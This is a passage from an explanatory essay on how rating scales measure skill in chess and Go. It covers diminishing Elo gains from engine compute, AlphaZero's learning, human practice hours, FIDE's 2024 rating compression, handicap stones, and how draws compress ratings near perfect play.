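Rating gains also shrank as computation grew in a larger test on another engine, Houdini 3. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos played up to 5,000 games per pairing. Doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while doubling it from 4 million to 8 million added 78. Stockfish gained only 20 points from a similar doubling at that level, so how quickly the gains shrink depends on the engine.

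Rating gains depend on multiplying the compute because chess positions multiply with each move of lookahead. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Each further move of lookahead therefore takes ten times the search. Every doubling of compute adds the same depth, about 0.3 of a move in this example, whether the search is shallow or deep. The rating gain per doubling therefore shrinks only if that extra depth is worth fewer points as the search gets deeper.

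Part of the reason is that strong programs draw more often, and a draw pulls the score towards 50%. Adam Hair measured the effect with a third engine, Gaviota, in a forum discussion titled *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* As the search grew from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move, the gain from each doubling fell from 194 points to 124. When he left out the draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245.

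Houdini's bend doesn't disappear as completely when draws are left out. At the lowest level in Laskos's test, the version with more search won 3,862 games and lost 352, about eleven wins for every loss. At the highest level, it won 290 and lost 70, about four wins for every loss. Counting only these decisive games, the gain falls from 416 points to 247. That is still a large drop, though much smaller than the drop from 303 to 78 when draws are counted.

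### How better algorithms straighten the line

Although the curve for a single engine bends like this, the historical trend in chess is nearly straight because programmers brought in new designs when old ones had little left to gain from faster hardware. Jones's Hex results follow the same pattern on a small scale. Every training run rose and then levelled off, and the straight line appears only when we take the best program at each amount of compute, which means moving to a larger network as the smaller ones level off.

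Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings in their data, and they suggest that the other 12% reflects factors such as algorithms that improved independently. But computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a straight-line fit can't show how much of the historical gain came from each.

Suppose that ten times the computing power is worth only 121 points, and that better algorithms add another 17 points every year. The computing power used by chess programs took about seven years to grow tenfold, so algorithms would add roughly 121 points in that time. A graph of rating against computing power would then show a perfectly straight line, rising 242 points for each tenfold increase. Computing power would seem to account for 100% of the variation, although algorithms had supplied half of the gain.

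Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this by describing computing power's contribution as including the algorithm changes needed to use it. They base their causal claim on engineers' experiments as well as the trend. Such experiments show that more computing power improves play, but not that it accounts for all 242 points.

Running a modern program on old hardware gives more direct evidence. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary home computer from 1997. In practice, home-computer programs reached that level only around 2006. Better software would therefore have reached it about nine years earlier, although Hippke warns that his matching of search speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

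We can't find the gain from algorithms by subtracting the hardware gain from the total, because the hardware gain depends on the starting point. Stockfish 8 gained about 390 points per tenfold increase in search over its whole range, which is more than the entire historical slope. Over the top four doublings, it gained only 80 points per tenfold increase.

The contributions of hardware and software may also be impossible to separate in principle. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments on this question. A new search method might add 20 Elo points on an old computer and 200 on a new one. The extra 180 points need both the method and the new computer, so any division of them between hardware and software is arbitrary.

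### What AlphaZero learned early and late

Rating gains can also be compared with what a program has learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed the chess version of AlphaZero through a million training steps. At many points, they tested whether a simple formula could recover familiar chess concepts from the network's internal activity. They also tested which of these concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who was winning.

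The network learned the value of the pieces first, mostly between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to influence its evaluation of positions around step 32,000. It discovered the standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000 and refined them slowly over hundreds of thousands of steps. These tests show that the network's activity contains information about a concept, but they can't prove that the network uses the concept as a human would.

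McGrath and colleagues also matched versions from different stages against each other, with 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones.

| Training steps | Gain from tactical openings | Gain from quiet openings |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 365 | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 152 | 123 |

The later doubling took twice as many steps as the earlier one and gained less than half as many points. Draws explain some of the smaller gain, as they do for Houdini. In the quiet openings, the share of draws rose from 22% to 58%. But in the tactical openings, the stronger version's wins per loss also fell, from 20 to about 4.

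Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, looked through 100 games from each pairing before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged what the pieces were worth in complicated positions. The version at 64,000 steps handled king safety better than the one at 32,000 and seemed somewhat stronger in every respect. By 128,000 steps, the program could predict which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a piece its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material.

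The program learned something different with each doubling of computation, and there is no obvious way to tell whether understanding king safety is a larger step than understanding the value of a rook. The earlier lessons do apply more widely. Piece values matter in almost every game, but whether a particular sacrifice is sound matters only in games where it comes up.

A newer explanation of the power laws builds on this difference between common and rare situations. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that positions in AlphaZero's Connect Four and Pentago games follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from language, in which a few items are very common and many are rare. In the simplest version, the tenth most common position appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often.

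Suppose a program learns positions in order of how common they are. Under this simple version of the law, the positions ranked 11 to 100 come up about as often in total as those ranked 101 to 1,000, or those ranked 1,001 to 10,000. To cover each further equal share of its games, the program has to learn ten times as many new positions as it did for the last. If each equal share added the same number of rating points, the rating would rise in a straight line while the number of positions learned grew exponentially.

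The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. In Connect Four, the researchers varied how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. This changed how steeply the frequency of positions fell off, and the exponent linking strength to network size changed with it. The explanation predicts this correlation, but making the moves less random also changes how well the programs play, which could affect the exponent by itself.

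## What equal rating gains mean for human players at different levels

Each further rating gain takes human players more work than the last, as it does chess programs, though researchers measure human work in hours instead of arithmetic operations. Hours measure effort rather than skill, since a player can practise for years without improving much. The quality of a player's moves, as judged by a chess engine, is a closer measure of skill. So is the number of extra stones a weaker Go player needs at the start to make the game even.

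### Hours of practice

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives. The players' ratings ran from 1490 to 2473. The time they had spent studying and playing with other people, including tournament games, predicted their ratings best, together with whether they had ever had a coach:

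rating = 946 + 243 × log10(hours with others) + 168 if coached

For a coached player, this gives a rating of 1600 after 100 hours, 1843 after 1,000 and 2086 after 10,000. Both steps add 243 points, but at 20 hours a week the first takes less than a year and the second nearly nine years. To gain 100 points, a player has to multiply their total hours by about 2.6, whatever their starting rating.

That slope is almost the same as the 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power that Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the human slope runs from 162 to 324. Over that range, gaining 100 points could take from 2 to 4.1 times as many hours.

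Even without a fitted equation, the average practice hours for players at different levels show that equal rating gains take more practice at higher levels. The hours in this table include practice alone and with others.

| Group | Average rating | Average hours so far | Extra hours per 100 points, compared with the group above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No international rating | 1780 | 8,303 | |
| International rating, no title | 2030 | 11,715 | 1,400 |
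| FIDE masters | 2165 | 19,618 | 5,900 |
| International masters | 2300 | 27,929 | 6,200 |

These are different people, so the last column doesn't show what any one player had to do to move up. The hours also include practice after a player had stopped improving. The totals are rough because the players had to remember their hours, sometimes over decades.

The equation also overestimates how long a successful player needs. It implies that a coached player needs about 29,000 hours of practice with others to reach 2200, the usual standard for a master. But the 34 players Gobet and Campitelli traced who had reached 2200 took an average of only 6,727 such hours. Part of the explanation is that the equation predicts the average rating of everybody with a given number of hours, while those who reach 2200 are mostly people who improved unusually fast with practice. Errors in the hours players remembered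 also flatten the fitted line, which makes each gain seem to take more hours than it did.

### How much players differ

Counting all kinds of practice, those 34 players took an average of 11,053 hours to reach 2200. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, about eight times as many. Counting only solitary practice, the slowest took 22 times as long as the fastest. Other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without reaching 2200.

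The same players' careers differ just as much when we follow them over time. In *The Role of Practice in Chess*, Campitelli and Gobet used old rating lists to compare those with a title to those with only an international rating. After three years of serious play, both groups had put in about the same number of hours, but the titled players were already some 80 points ahead. From then on, the titled players gained about 7 points a year and the others about 1. Campitelli and Gobet think an earlier start may explain the difference. They advise caution about the exact ratings because the averages leave out players in any year they had no international rating.

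Some people improve much faster than that. Regan told Krunic (*Changes in FIDE Chess Ratings in 2024*, 2024) that as a boy he went from about 1400 to over 2200 on the American scale in two years.

Intelligence also affects how much players gain from practice. Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, tracked chess players through their careers. The sample was 90 players, all from Austria, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. Inverse's *Is intelligence or practice more important in chess* quotes the researchers' estimate that intelligence and practice together account for about 47% of the variance.

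The kind of practice matters too. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* analysed the logged activity of 44,213 Chess.com players. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, although deliberate practice improved their ratings much more efficiently. If stronger players spend a larger share of their time on deliberate practice, counting every hour of practice equally will understate how hard the later gains are.

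More practice does not always bring a higher rating. *Individual differences in expertise development over decades in a complex intellectual domain* measured practice by the number of internationally rated games and found that players typically approach their ceiling by around 750 games. A player near that ceiling may be unable to gain another 100 points, however many more hours they practice.

Even the direction of cause is uncertain, as Gobet and Campitelli themselves point out, because winning encourages people to practise. Their evidence supports the rough statement that players with higher ratings have put in many more hours per rating point, but it can't establish how many hours a 100-point gain takes for everyone.

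### How many patterns a master knows

Researchers have also tried to measure what players learn from all this practice. According to an influential theory from the early 1970s, chess players learn to recognise "chunks", familiar groups of pieces, and associate them with possible moves. After a brief look at a position from a real game, a master can replace most of the pieces correctly, because a few chunks cover the whole board.

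In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a computer program that did the same memory task using a store of chunks. It imitated the recall of a class A player, one rated between 1800 and 2000. They used it to estimate that chess expertise takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, which later writers usually give as 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding disputed the estimate.

Suppose chunks worked like the strategies in Jones's pool model, where tenfold growth in the pool always adds 400 points. A master with 50,000 chunks would then be 400 points above a player with 5,000, who would be 400 above a player with 500. The first 400-point gain would take 4,500 new chunks and the second 45,000. Nobody has counted chunks accurately enough to test this. The top of Simon and Gilmartin's range is ten times the bottom, so in this model it would cover players 400 points apart. Their estimate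 also comes from a memory task, and remembering a position is easier than finding the best move in it.

Simon and his colleague William Chase similarly estimated that a class A player has 1,000 to 5,000 hours of experience and a master has 10,000 to 50,000. The middles of those two rating classes are 400 points apart, so their figures imply a gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase in hours, compared with Gobet and Campitelli's 243. Both estimates imply that equal rating gains require multiplying the hours, but by quite different factors.

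### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Kenneth Regan measures how well people play without looking at who won. He runs each position from a game through a strong engine such as Stockfish, which ranks the legal moves and gives each a value in pawns. If the engine values its best move at +0.60 and the player chose one worth +0.35, the player has lost a quarter of a pawn. Regan then groups players by rating and averages their moves. His notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* list several measures, of which three matter most here:

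- The match rate is the share of moves on which the player chose the engine's favourite.
- The scaled error is the average value lost per move, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player already was.
- The top-three rate gives credit for any of the engine's three best moves, provided that it is at most half a pawn worse than the best.

If Elo badly distorted the quality of play, a graph of these measures against rating should bend sharply. Instead, some of them are nearly straight. For the Chess Olympiad of September 2024, in which national teams compete, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* gives this fitted line:

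scaled error = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

Every 100 rating points therefore corresponds to a reduction of about 0.011 pawns of error per move, among both club players and grandmasters. On this measure, equal rating gains mean equal improvements at both levels, although Elo's own model allowed 200 points to mean 8 units of quality among novices and only 2 among grandmasters. This substantially supports Felten's choice of Elo as the measure of chess skill, because Regan's numbers come from the moves in games rather than their results.

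But pawns per move is also a choice of unit. The table below restates the fitted line as the number of moves a player takes to lose a pawn's worth of value.

| Rating | Scaled error per move | Moves per pawn lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 0.199 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 0.132 | 7.6 |
| 2600 | 0.065 | 15.3 |

The error falls by 0.067 on each 600-point step, so progress looks steady. The number of moves per pawn lost rises by about 2.5 on the lower step and by almost 8 on the upper one, so the same progress seems to speed up. The same problem arises when drivers compare litres per 100 kilometres with kilometres per litre. A person who thinks of accuracy as going longer between mistakes will prefer the last column, and nothing in the games shows that this preference is wrong.

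Regan thinks that both the match rate and the scaled error should be strictly linear in rating across the whole range of human skill. He bases this on Elo's rule that a given rating difference means the same odds at every level, and he told Krunic that using curves where the theory calls for straight lines is "a mathematical original sin". But the rule alone doesn't require straight lines. It concerns only results, and it would still hold if a grandmaster could gain the same advantage as a weaker player from a smaller reduction in error. For the lines to be straight, equal improvements in the moves must also bring equal improvements in the odds. Regan's graphs are the evidence that this is true of chess.

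The evidence is mixed because only some of the measures change in a straight line with rating. In games from 2010 to 2019, a straight line accounted for 98.6% of the variation in scaled error between rating groups. Over the same period, the match rate and the rate of errors of a quarter of a pawn or more both followed clear curves. These measures therefore can't all be straight-line functions of skill.

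Raw measures also don't account for how hard the positions were. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan compares this to judging a baseball player without considering how good the pitchers were. Grandmasters face other grandmasters, who set harder problems, so the same error rate may represent more skill at the top than at the bottom. The engine also limits the measurement. Leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, and Regan trusts his analysis up to a rating of about 3100. The fitted line for scaled error reaches zero near 3190, so it can't continue straight to the ratings of the best programs.

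### The kink at 2000 and FIDE's repair

Some of the bending came from the ratings themselves. Jeff Sonas, a database consultant who advises FIDE, compared millions of results with the scores that the ratings predicted. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he found that players with a 200-point advantage had scored only 68% over the previous five years, instead of the predicted 76%.

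The problem was worst below 2000. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed like players rated 1731. The 1,000-point rating gap between the two groups was therefore only a 587-point gap in performance. Sonas measured the gap in eight or ten other ways and kept getting about 60% of the rating difference. A 100-point advantage below 2000 was worth about 60 points, which means an expected score of 59% instead of 64%.

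Sonas mainly blamed the formula for a new player's first rating. Suppose a newcomer who plays at the level of a 1300 enters the list at 1100. An established 1300 player has an expected score of 0.76 against him but will average about 0.5. With K at 20, she loses an average of 5.2 points per game without playing any worse. She is then underrated and in turn takes points from her next opponents.

Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers whose first rating was too high roughly balanced those whose first rating was too low. Then FIDE made it easier to get a rating, and large numbers of weak and young players joined the list. From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, the range where first ratings were furthest below players' true level. Sonas called the result a "deflation engine". The losses began at the bottom and reached the top players last, because top players mostly play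 each other. This stretched the scale instead of lowering everyone equally.

Age could also explain the favourites' poor scores. Children improve faster than their ratings rise, and older players decline faster than theirs fall, so the real gap between them is often smaller than the official one. Sonas (2023), in the supplemental report to *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, accepted both effects but held that ratings had become too spread out for players of all ages.

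The repair took effect on 1 March 2024, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) records. FIDE gave every player below 2000 a one-time increase:

increase = 0.40 × (2000 − rating)

A player rated 1500 moved to 1700 and a player rated 1600 to 1760, so the gap between them shrank from 100 points to 60. FIDE compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 without changing the order of the players. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* gives the scale of the change in its title. FIDE also began counting two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each newcomer's first rating, to keep the range from stretching again.

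None of those players had become any better at chess overnight. The old scale could also mislead in a less obvious way. A player who gained 50 points a year for twenty years under the old ratings, from 1500 to 2500, would seem to have improved steadily. Measured by her odds of winning, though, her progress sped up, from about 30 points a year in the first decade to close to 50 in the second.

Sonas estimated from simulations that the repair would remove about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. Part of the rest comes from ratings above 2000, which FIDE did not adjust even though they were also too spread out, to a lesser degree.

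Regan supported the proposal because he had found the same boundary by analysing players' moves. On his graph of the top-three rate for 2010 to 2019, the points follow two straight lines that meet near 2000. Extending the upper line downwards gives players rated 1000 a rating of about 1335, close to Sonas's 1400. Game results and moves are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is good support for the proposal.

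This support is weaker than it looks, because Regan might have chosen another measure. When he applied the correction to the same games, the match rate became almost perfectly straight. The scaled error, which had been straight, became less so, and a line accounted for about 96% of its variation, down from 98.6%. A smaller correction of 300 points did a little better on that measure. Most of the difference disappeared when he left out the lowest rating groups.

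Games played after the repair showed a similar pattern at first. In the second half of 2024, the match rate followed a straight line but the scaled error curved. Regan took this as a possible sign that FIDE had raised the lowest ratings too far. By January 2025 both lines were close to straight, and he said the correction was in good order, though he still thought the 1400 minimum was too high.

Game results gave FIDE a better reason to repair its rating scale than any of these graphs do. In the Elo system, equal rating gaps are supposed to mean equal odds, and the results showed that they didn't. Researchers would have to agree on how to measure the quality of moves before they could settle whether equal steps on the repaired scale are also equal steps in quality of play.

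### Handicap stones in Go

Go has a unit of skill, the handicap stone, that is older than any rating formula. Players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with several extra stones. Ranks are based on this handicap. They run from beginners' kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu, into the dan grades, which count up from 1 dan. Each grade is worth about one stone, so a player three grades below her opponent needs about three extra stones for an even game.

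The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* gives each grade 100 points, so that 1 kyu is 2000 and 1 dan is 2100. It also counts handicap games, which help to keep the ratings tied to the grades. To predict results, it converts a rating r with the formula

β(r) = −7 × ln(3300 − r)

and then applies the logistic curve to the difference between the two players' values of β. With a few lines of algebra, the odds for player 1 against player 2 in a game without handicap come out as

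odds = ((3300 − r2)/(3300 − r1))^7

For a player rated 1100 against one rated 1000, this ratio is (2300/2200)^7, or about 1.37 to 1. For a player rated 2700 against one rated 2600, it is (700/600)^7, or about 2.9 to 1.

| One grade apart | Go ratings | Stronger player's expected score | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 kyu against 20 kyu | 200 and 100 | 56% | 39 |
| 10 kyu against 11 kyu | 1100 and 1000 | 58% | 54 |
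| 1 dan against 1 kyu | 2100 and 2000 | 64% | 97 |
| 7 dan against 6 dan | 2700 and 2600 | 75% | 187 |

A one-stone difference in strength decides far more games among strong players than among weak ones. In describing the rating system it replaced in 2021, the European Go Federation explained that stronger players are more consistent. That system's figures differed from the present ones but followed the same pattern. It gave a 20 kyu about a 38% chance against someone one grade stronger, where the present formula gives 44%.

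Elo's calculations about unequal spreads left this possibility open. As players improve, their performances vary less when measured in stones, so the same increase in the odds of winning corresponds to a smaller gain in stones. A gain of 200 Elo points is worth about three and a half stones to an 11 kyu player but only about one to a 6 dan.

If the program that gains 50 Elo points a year played Go and started at 20 kyu, it would have to climb 26 grades to reach 7 dan. The first 13 would take less than 13 years, and the other 13 would take another 28. Its Elo graph would be a straight line over those four decades, but a graph of the handicap it needed against a fixed opponent would show its progress slowing.

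Whether a Go player's skill is growing more slowly while their Elo rises steadily depends on whether a handicap stone represents the same amount of skill at every level. There is a good case that it does, since stones are physical objects and the handicap that makes a game even can be found by playing. But a beginner may waste most of an extra stone's value. If so, a one-stone gap between two beginners could reflect a smaller difference in skill than a one-stone gap between two experts, and stones and Elo would then agree more closely as measures of skill.

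The figures for weak players are also the least certain. The federation warns that its ratings may not match the lower kyu grades well, partly because countries award those grades differently. Gennan, a forum contributor who describes his work on the revised system in *Revised European go ratings*, argues for giving handicap games full weight because they keep distant parts of the scale consistent with each other. He adds that most of the information about ranks below 20 kyu is lost.

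The difference between stones and odds matters for the Go programs that Thompson and colleagues studied, because the programs' ratings came from amateur ranks and handicap stones. If the federation's formula holds for programs as well as people, a steady gain in stones is an accelerating gain in Elo. A program that gained one stone for every tenfold increase in computing power would gain 54 Elo points from each increase around 11 kyu and 187 around 6 dan.

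## Draws and perfect play at the top of the scale

Strong Go players turn a one-stone advantage into more wins than weak players do. In chess, a small advantage can bring fewer wins among top players than among weaker ones, because a game usually ends in a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake. Two very strong players may differ a lot in how often they make mistakes and still have almost the same rating.

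### When errors become rare

A toy model shows how this happens. Two players make 50 moves each and alternate who moves first. Whoever errs first loses, and a game without errors is a draw. One player errs half as often as the other.

Suppose two players make errors on 1% and 2% of their moves. The chance that neither errs in one pair of moves is 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.9702, so the chance that neither errs in a fifty-move game is 0.9702^50, or 22%. In the other 78% of games someone errs, and about two times in three it is the weaker player. The better player therefore wins 52% of the games and draws 22%, which gives a score of 0.63 and a lead of 93 Elo points.

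| Error rates per move | Better player wins | Draws | Better player loses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 68% | 0% | 32% | 130 |
| 1% and 2% | 52% | 22% | 26% | 93 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 9.3% | 86.1% | 4.6% | 16 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1.7 |

The better player wins about two games for every loss in all four rows, but draws pull the score towards 0.5. If skill is measured by the time between errors, the two players are equally far apart in every row. The rating gap in the bottom row still accurately reflects the results, since a score of 0.502 is almost even.

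The model also has a highest possible rating. Against a perfect opponent, a player who errs on 1% of moves never wins, but it plays all 50 moves without an error in 0.99^50, or about 60%, of games and draws those. Its score is therefore 0.30, which means a perfect player is rated only 145 points higher. The player can't gain more than that, however many times it halves its error rate. At 50 points a year, our program would reach that limit in less than three years.

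Real chess is more complicated than the model, because errors differ in size and opponents often fail to punish them. Draws also don't explain all of the shrinkage in the Houdini test. The ratio of wins to losses fell there too, while in the model it stays near two.

### The rating of perfect play

Felten made a similar argument in the Princeton CITP post that introduced ExpElo. If Alice errs on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves, she errs about once every two games. Felten supposed that she plays half her games without an error and draws them against a perfect player, whom he called God. At worst she loses all the others, so she scores at least 25%. The rating gap is then at most

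400 × log10(0.75/0.25) = 191 points

which Felten rounded to 200. His bound is slightly generous, because some games contain two errors and so more than half contain none.

The bound gives only a distance from perfect play, so Felten used Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600. Stockfish was near 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps near 3500, so he expected computer chess ratings to level off within a few years on either the Elo or the ExpElo scale.

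Regan's figure came from an extrapolation. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted a line to human players' ratings and average errors:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The line fitted to players' ratings and average errors reaches zero error at a rating of 3571. Those players were rated between 2200 and 2700, so this estimate assumes that the line holds for almost 900 points beyond them. "Zero error" also means agreement with one engine, Rybka 3, searching to a fixed depth.

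He supported the estimate with an argument about Vladimir Kramnik, then rated about 2800. If Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against a perfect player, he would score 1%, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points and puts perfect play just under 3600. This result depends heavily on the guessed draw rate, since one draw in 500 games would put perfect play at 4000. It also depends on the link function. With Elo's original bell curve, one draw in fifty would put perfect play near 3460.

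Regan has since become less definite. In his 2025 notes for the University at Buffalo, he defines a "top-class" player as one that scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, including one that knows exactly how it plays. He thinks it plausible that the best programs already meet this standard on ordinary hardware, if they have enough time and vary their moves a little. Without the variation, an opponent could steer towards positions where the program is known to err. If they do meet it, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above them, and Regan gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

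His newer data do not narrow the range. The line for scaled error reaches zero near 3190, while the line for agreement with the engine's favourite move reaches 100% only above 5000. Both ratings are above the level at which he trusts his analysis.

Perfect play need not earn the highest rating. A player who never makes a losing move, but chooses at random among the moves that keep the draw, could give weak opponents easy draws. An engine that sets traps might beat those opponents and earn a higher rating, even though it sometimes errs. Regan's definition avoids this problem because his bound applies to both players.

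A reader of Felten's post, an International Master in correspondence chess, suggested a more direct test. Endgame tablebases record the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so testers could switch off an engine's access to them and count its mistakes. This would measure the engine against perfect play, but only in endings.

### What engines are rated now

Ratings did level off, though later than Felten expected. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists successive versions of Stockfish at several time limits. At the longest limit, the rating rose from 3397 for the February 2018 version to 3606 for the October 2021 version, or 56 points a year. By January 2026 it had reached only 3665, a rise of 14 points a year. At the shortest limit, the yearly gain fell from 98 points to 25.

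A rating of 3665 is above Regan's old estimate for perfect play but doesn't refute it, because he extrapolated from the ratings of human players, while engine lists rate programs that mostly play each other. The same version, Stockfish 18, is rated 3553 at the index's shortest time limit and 3803 by SCCT (2026), a hobbyist list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 in one chess variant with its own starting positions and 4093 in Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank.

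The gap between 3553 and 4093 can't be read as a 540-point difference in skill, because each list sets its own zero and the games differ in openings, time limits, hardware and opponents. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics* warns that even two lists from CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, come from separate databases for faster and slower games and are "not comparable to each other".

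Adding a constant to one rating list would not necessarily make it match another, because the gap between them can vary with engine strength. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the engine developer Kaufman compared a CCRL list with one from another testing group, CEGT. The lists roughly agreed around 3500, but CCRL rated most engines of strong amateur level perhaps 200 to 250 points higher. An engine that climbed from that level to 3500 would therefore gain perhaps 200 to 250 points more on CEGT's list. Kaufman attributed the difference to the programs the groups use to calculate ratings from results.

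Draws also narrow the rating gaps at the top of a list. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that two new versions of Stockfish were ranked below an older one. Banks replied that hundreds of games were still to come. He added that the top engines search so deeply that they have difficulty beating each other from balanced openings, so they draw often and their ratings stay close together.

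### Why testers start from unbalanced openings

Many testers now avoid these draws by starting games from positions where White is already clearly better. Stefan Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* collects such positions from the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players. In the set he recommends, an engine evaluates White as about 0.9 pawns ahead. Each engine plays both sides of an opening, so neither benefits overall.

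From a balanced opening, a slightly stronger engine usually draws both games, one with each color. If White starts close to winning, the stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1.5 points out of 2. When White's advantage is too large, White wins both games and each engine gets one point.

Pohl tested this by having Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games against the engine Torch 1 from each of many sets of openings. The last column of this table excludes draws.

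| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish loses | Rating gap | Gap from decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, one set | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 | 202 |
| Balanced, another set | 78 | 911 | 11 | 24 | 340 |
| White ahead by about 0.9 pawns | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 | 217 |
| White ahead by about 1.1 pawns | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 | 101 |

The two programs and their thinking time stayed the same, yet the gap between them was anything from 15 points to 85. Leaving out the draws does not reveal a true gap underneath, since that figure varies from 101 to 340. (The 340 rests on only eleven losses, so it is very uncertain.)

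An earlier test by Pohl, reported in *UHO 2022 Openings released*, followed the same pattern. Stockfish 14.1 led the engine KomodoDragon by 14 to 38 points from four balanced sets of openings and by up to 98 from unbalanced ones. The lead fell to 65 when White's advantage was so large that only 27% of games were drawn. Pohl recommends choosing openings that produce draws in about 45% to 60% of games, which means giving White a larger advantage as engines improve.

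How much progress an engine appears to make depends on how it is tested. The developers of Stockfish put version 18 up to 46 points ahead of version 17, and version 19 up to 44 points ahead of version 18, which suggests steady progress. Pohl notes that Fishtest, their testing network, uses an unbalanced set of openings. The SCCT list shows almost no progress from version 17 to version 18, a gain of only 3 points, while the Computer Chess Index shows a gain of 10 to 31 points, depending on the time limit.

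Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, warned that if some testers in a group use unbalanced openings and others use balanced ones, a new top engine's rating will depend largely on the mixture. In Pohl's test, Stockfish 16 would lead by 15 points if all games started from the first balanced set, by about 50 if half started from the recommended unbalanced set, and by 85 if all did.

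Some testers object that many of the opening positions are too imbalanced. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a Stockfish developer replied that the team was tracking how sharp its openings were but saw no urgent need to change them.

Unbalanced openings raise the ceiling on ratings but don't remove it. Kappe, in *UHO Draw Death?*, suggests that as the best engines get stronger, more pairs of games may end 1–1. Two perfect engines would tie every pair, because any starting position is either a draw or a win for the same side in both games, and the engines switch sides between games.

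### A rating system that expects draws

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move and are allowed to consult engines, so their best games are probably among the closest to perfect play. About 95% of games between the top players end in draws, and by 2021 their Elo ratings had stagnated. That year the International Correspondence Chess Federation asked a Harvard statistician to design a new rating system, which he describes in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025).

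Glickman examined 149,731 correspondence games in which the players' ratings differed by exactly 50 points. Elo's formula predicts a score of 0.57 for the higher-rated player in each. The log-odds of a draw rose almost linearly with the players' average rating, flattening slightly at the very top. An analysis on Lichess found that draws between equally rated players also become more common at higher ratings in over-the-board games.

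His system gives wins, draws and losses separate probabilities. If the players' strengths on a logarithmic scale are a and b, each result has a weight:

win for A: e^a

win for B: e^b

draw: e^(β0 + (1 + β1) × (a + b)/2)

The probability of a result is its weight divided by the sum of all three. β0 sets how common draws are in general, and a positive β1 makes them more common as the players get stronger. (Glickman's full model also includes the advantage of having White, which the federation voted to leave out.)

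Dividing the first weight by the second gives e^(a − b), which does not involve draws. A lead of 400 points in this system therefore means ten wins for every loss, however many games are drawn. With the values that best predicted results, two players rated 1500 draw 42% of their games and two rated 2500 draw 95%, so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.58 around 1500 but only 0.507 around 2500. Elo's formula gives 0.64 at both levels.

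In the toy model, a scale like this would keep the players 120 to 130 points apart in every row. But the federation rejected the version that predicted results best, because it would have put many players rated 2400 and above over 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. That version also let ratings fluctuate too much and moved top players' ratings too little after a draw, even though stagnant ratings were a main reason for the reform. The version in use since 2023 assumes draw rates of 60% at 1500 and 80% at 2500. Those values were a compromise between predictive accuracy and what members would find credible, so policy partly determines the distances between players on the new scale.

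If strong players draw more often, a draw is evidence that both players are strong, so the unmodified rating update would raise both ratings after a draw between equals. Glickman considered this undesirable and fixed the value of a draw at exactly half a point. The unmodified update could have given two rivals some credit for improving together, but it would also have rewarded any two equals who agreed to a quick draw.

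### How long the scale is in different games

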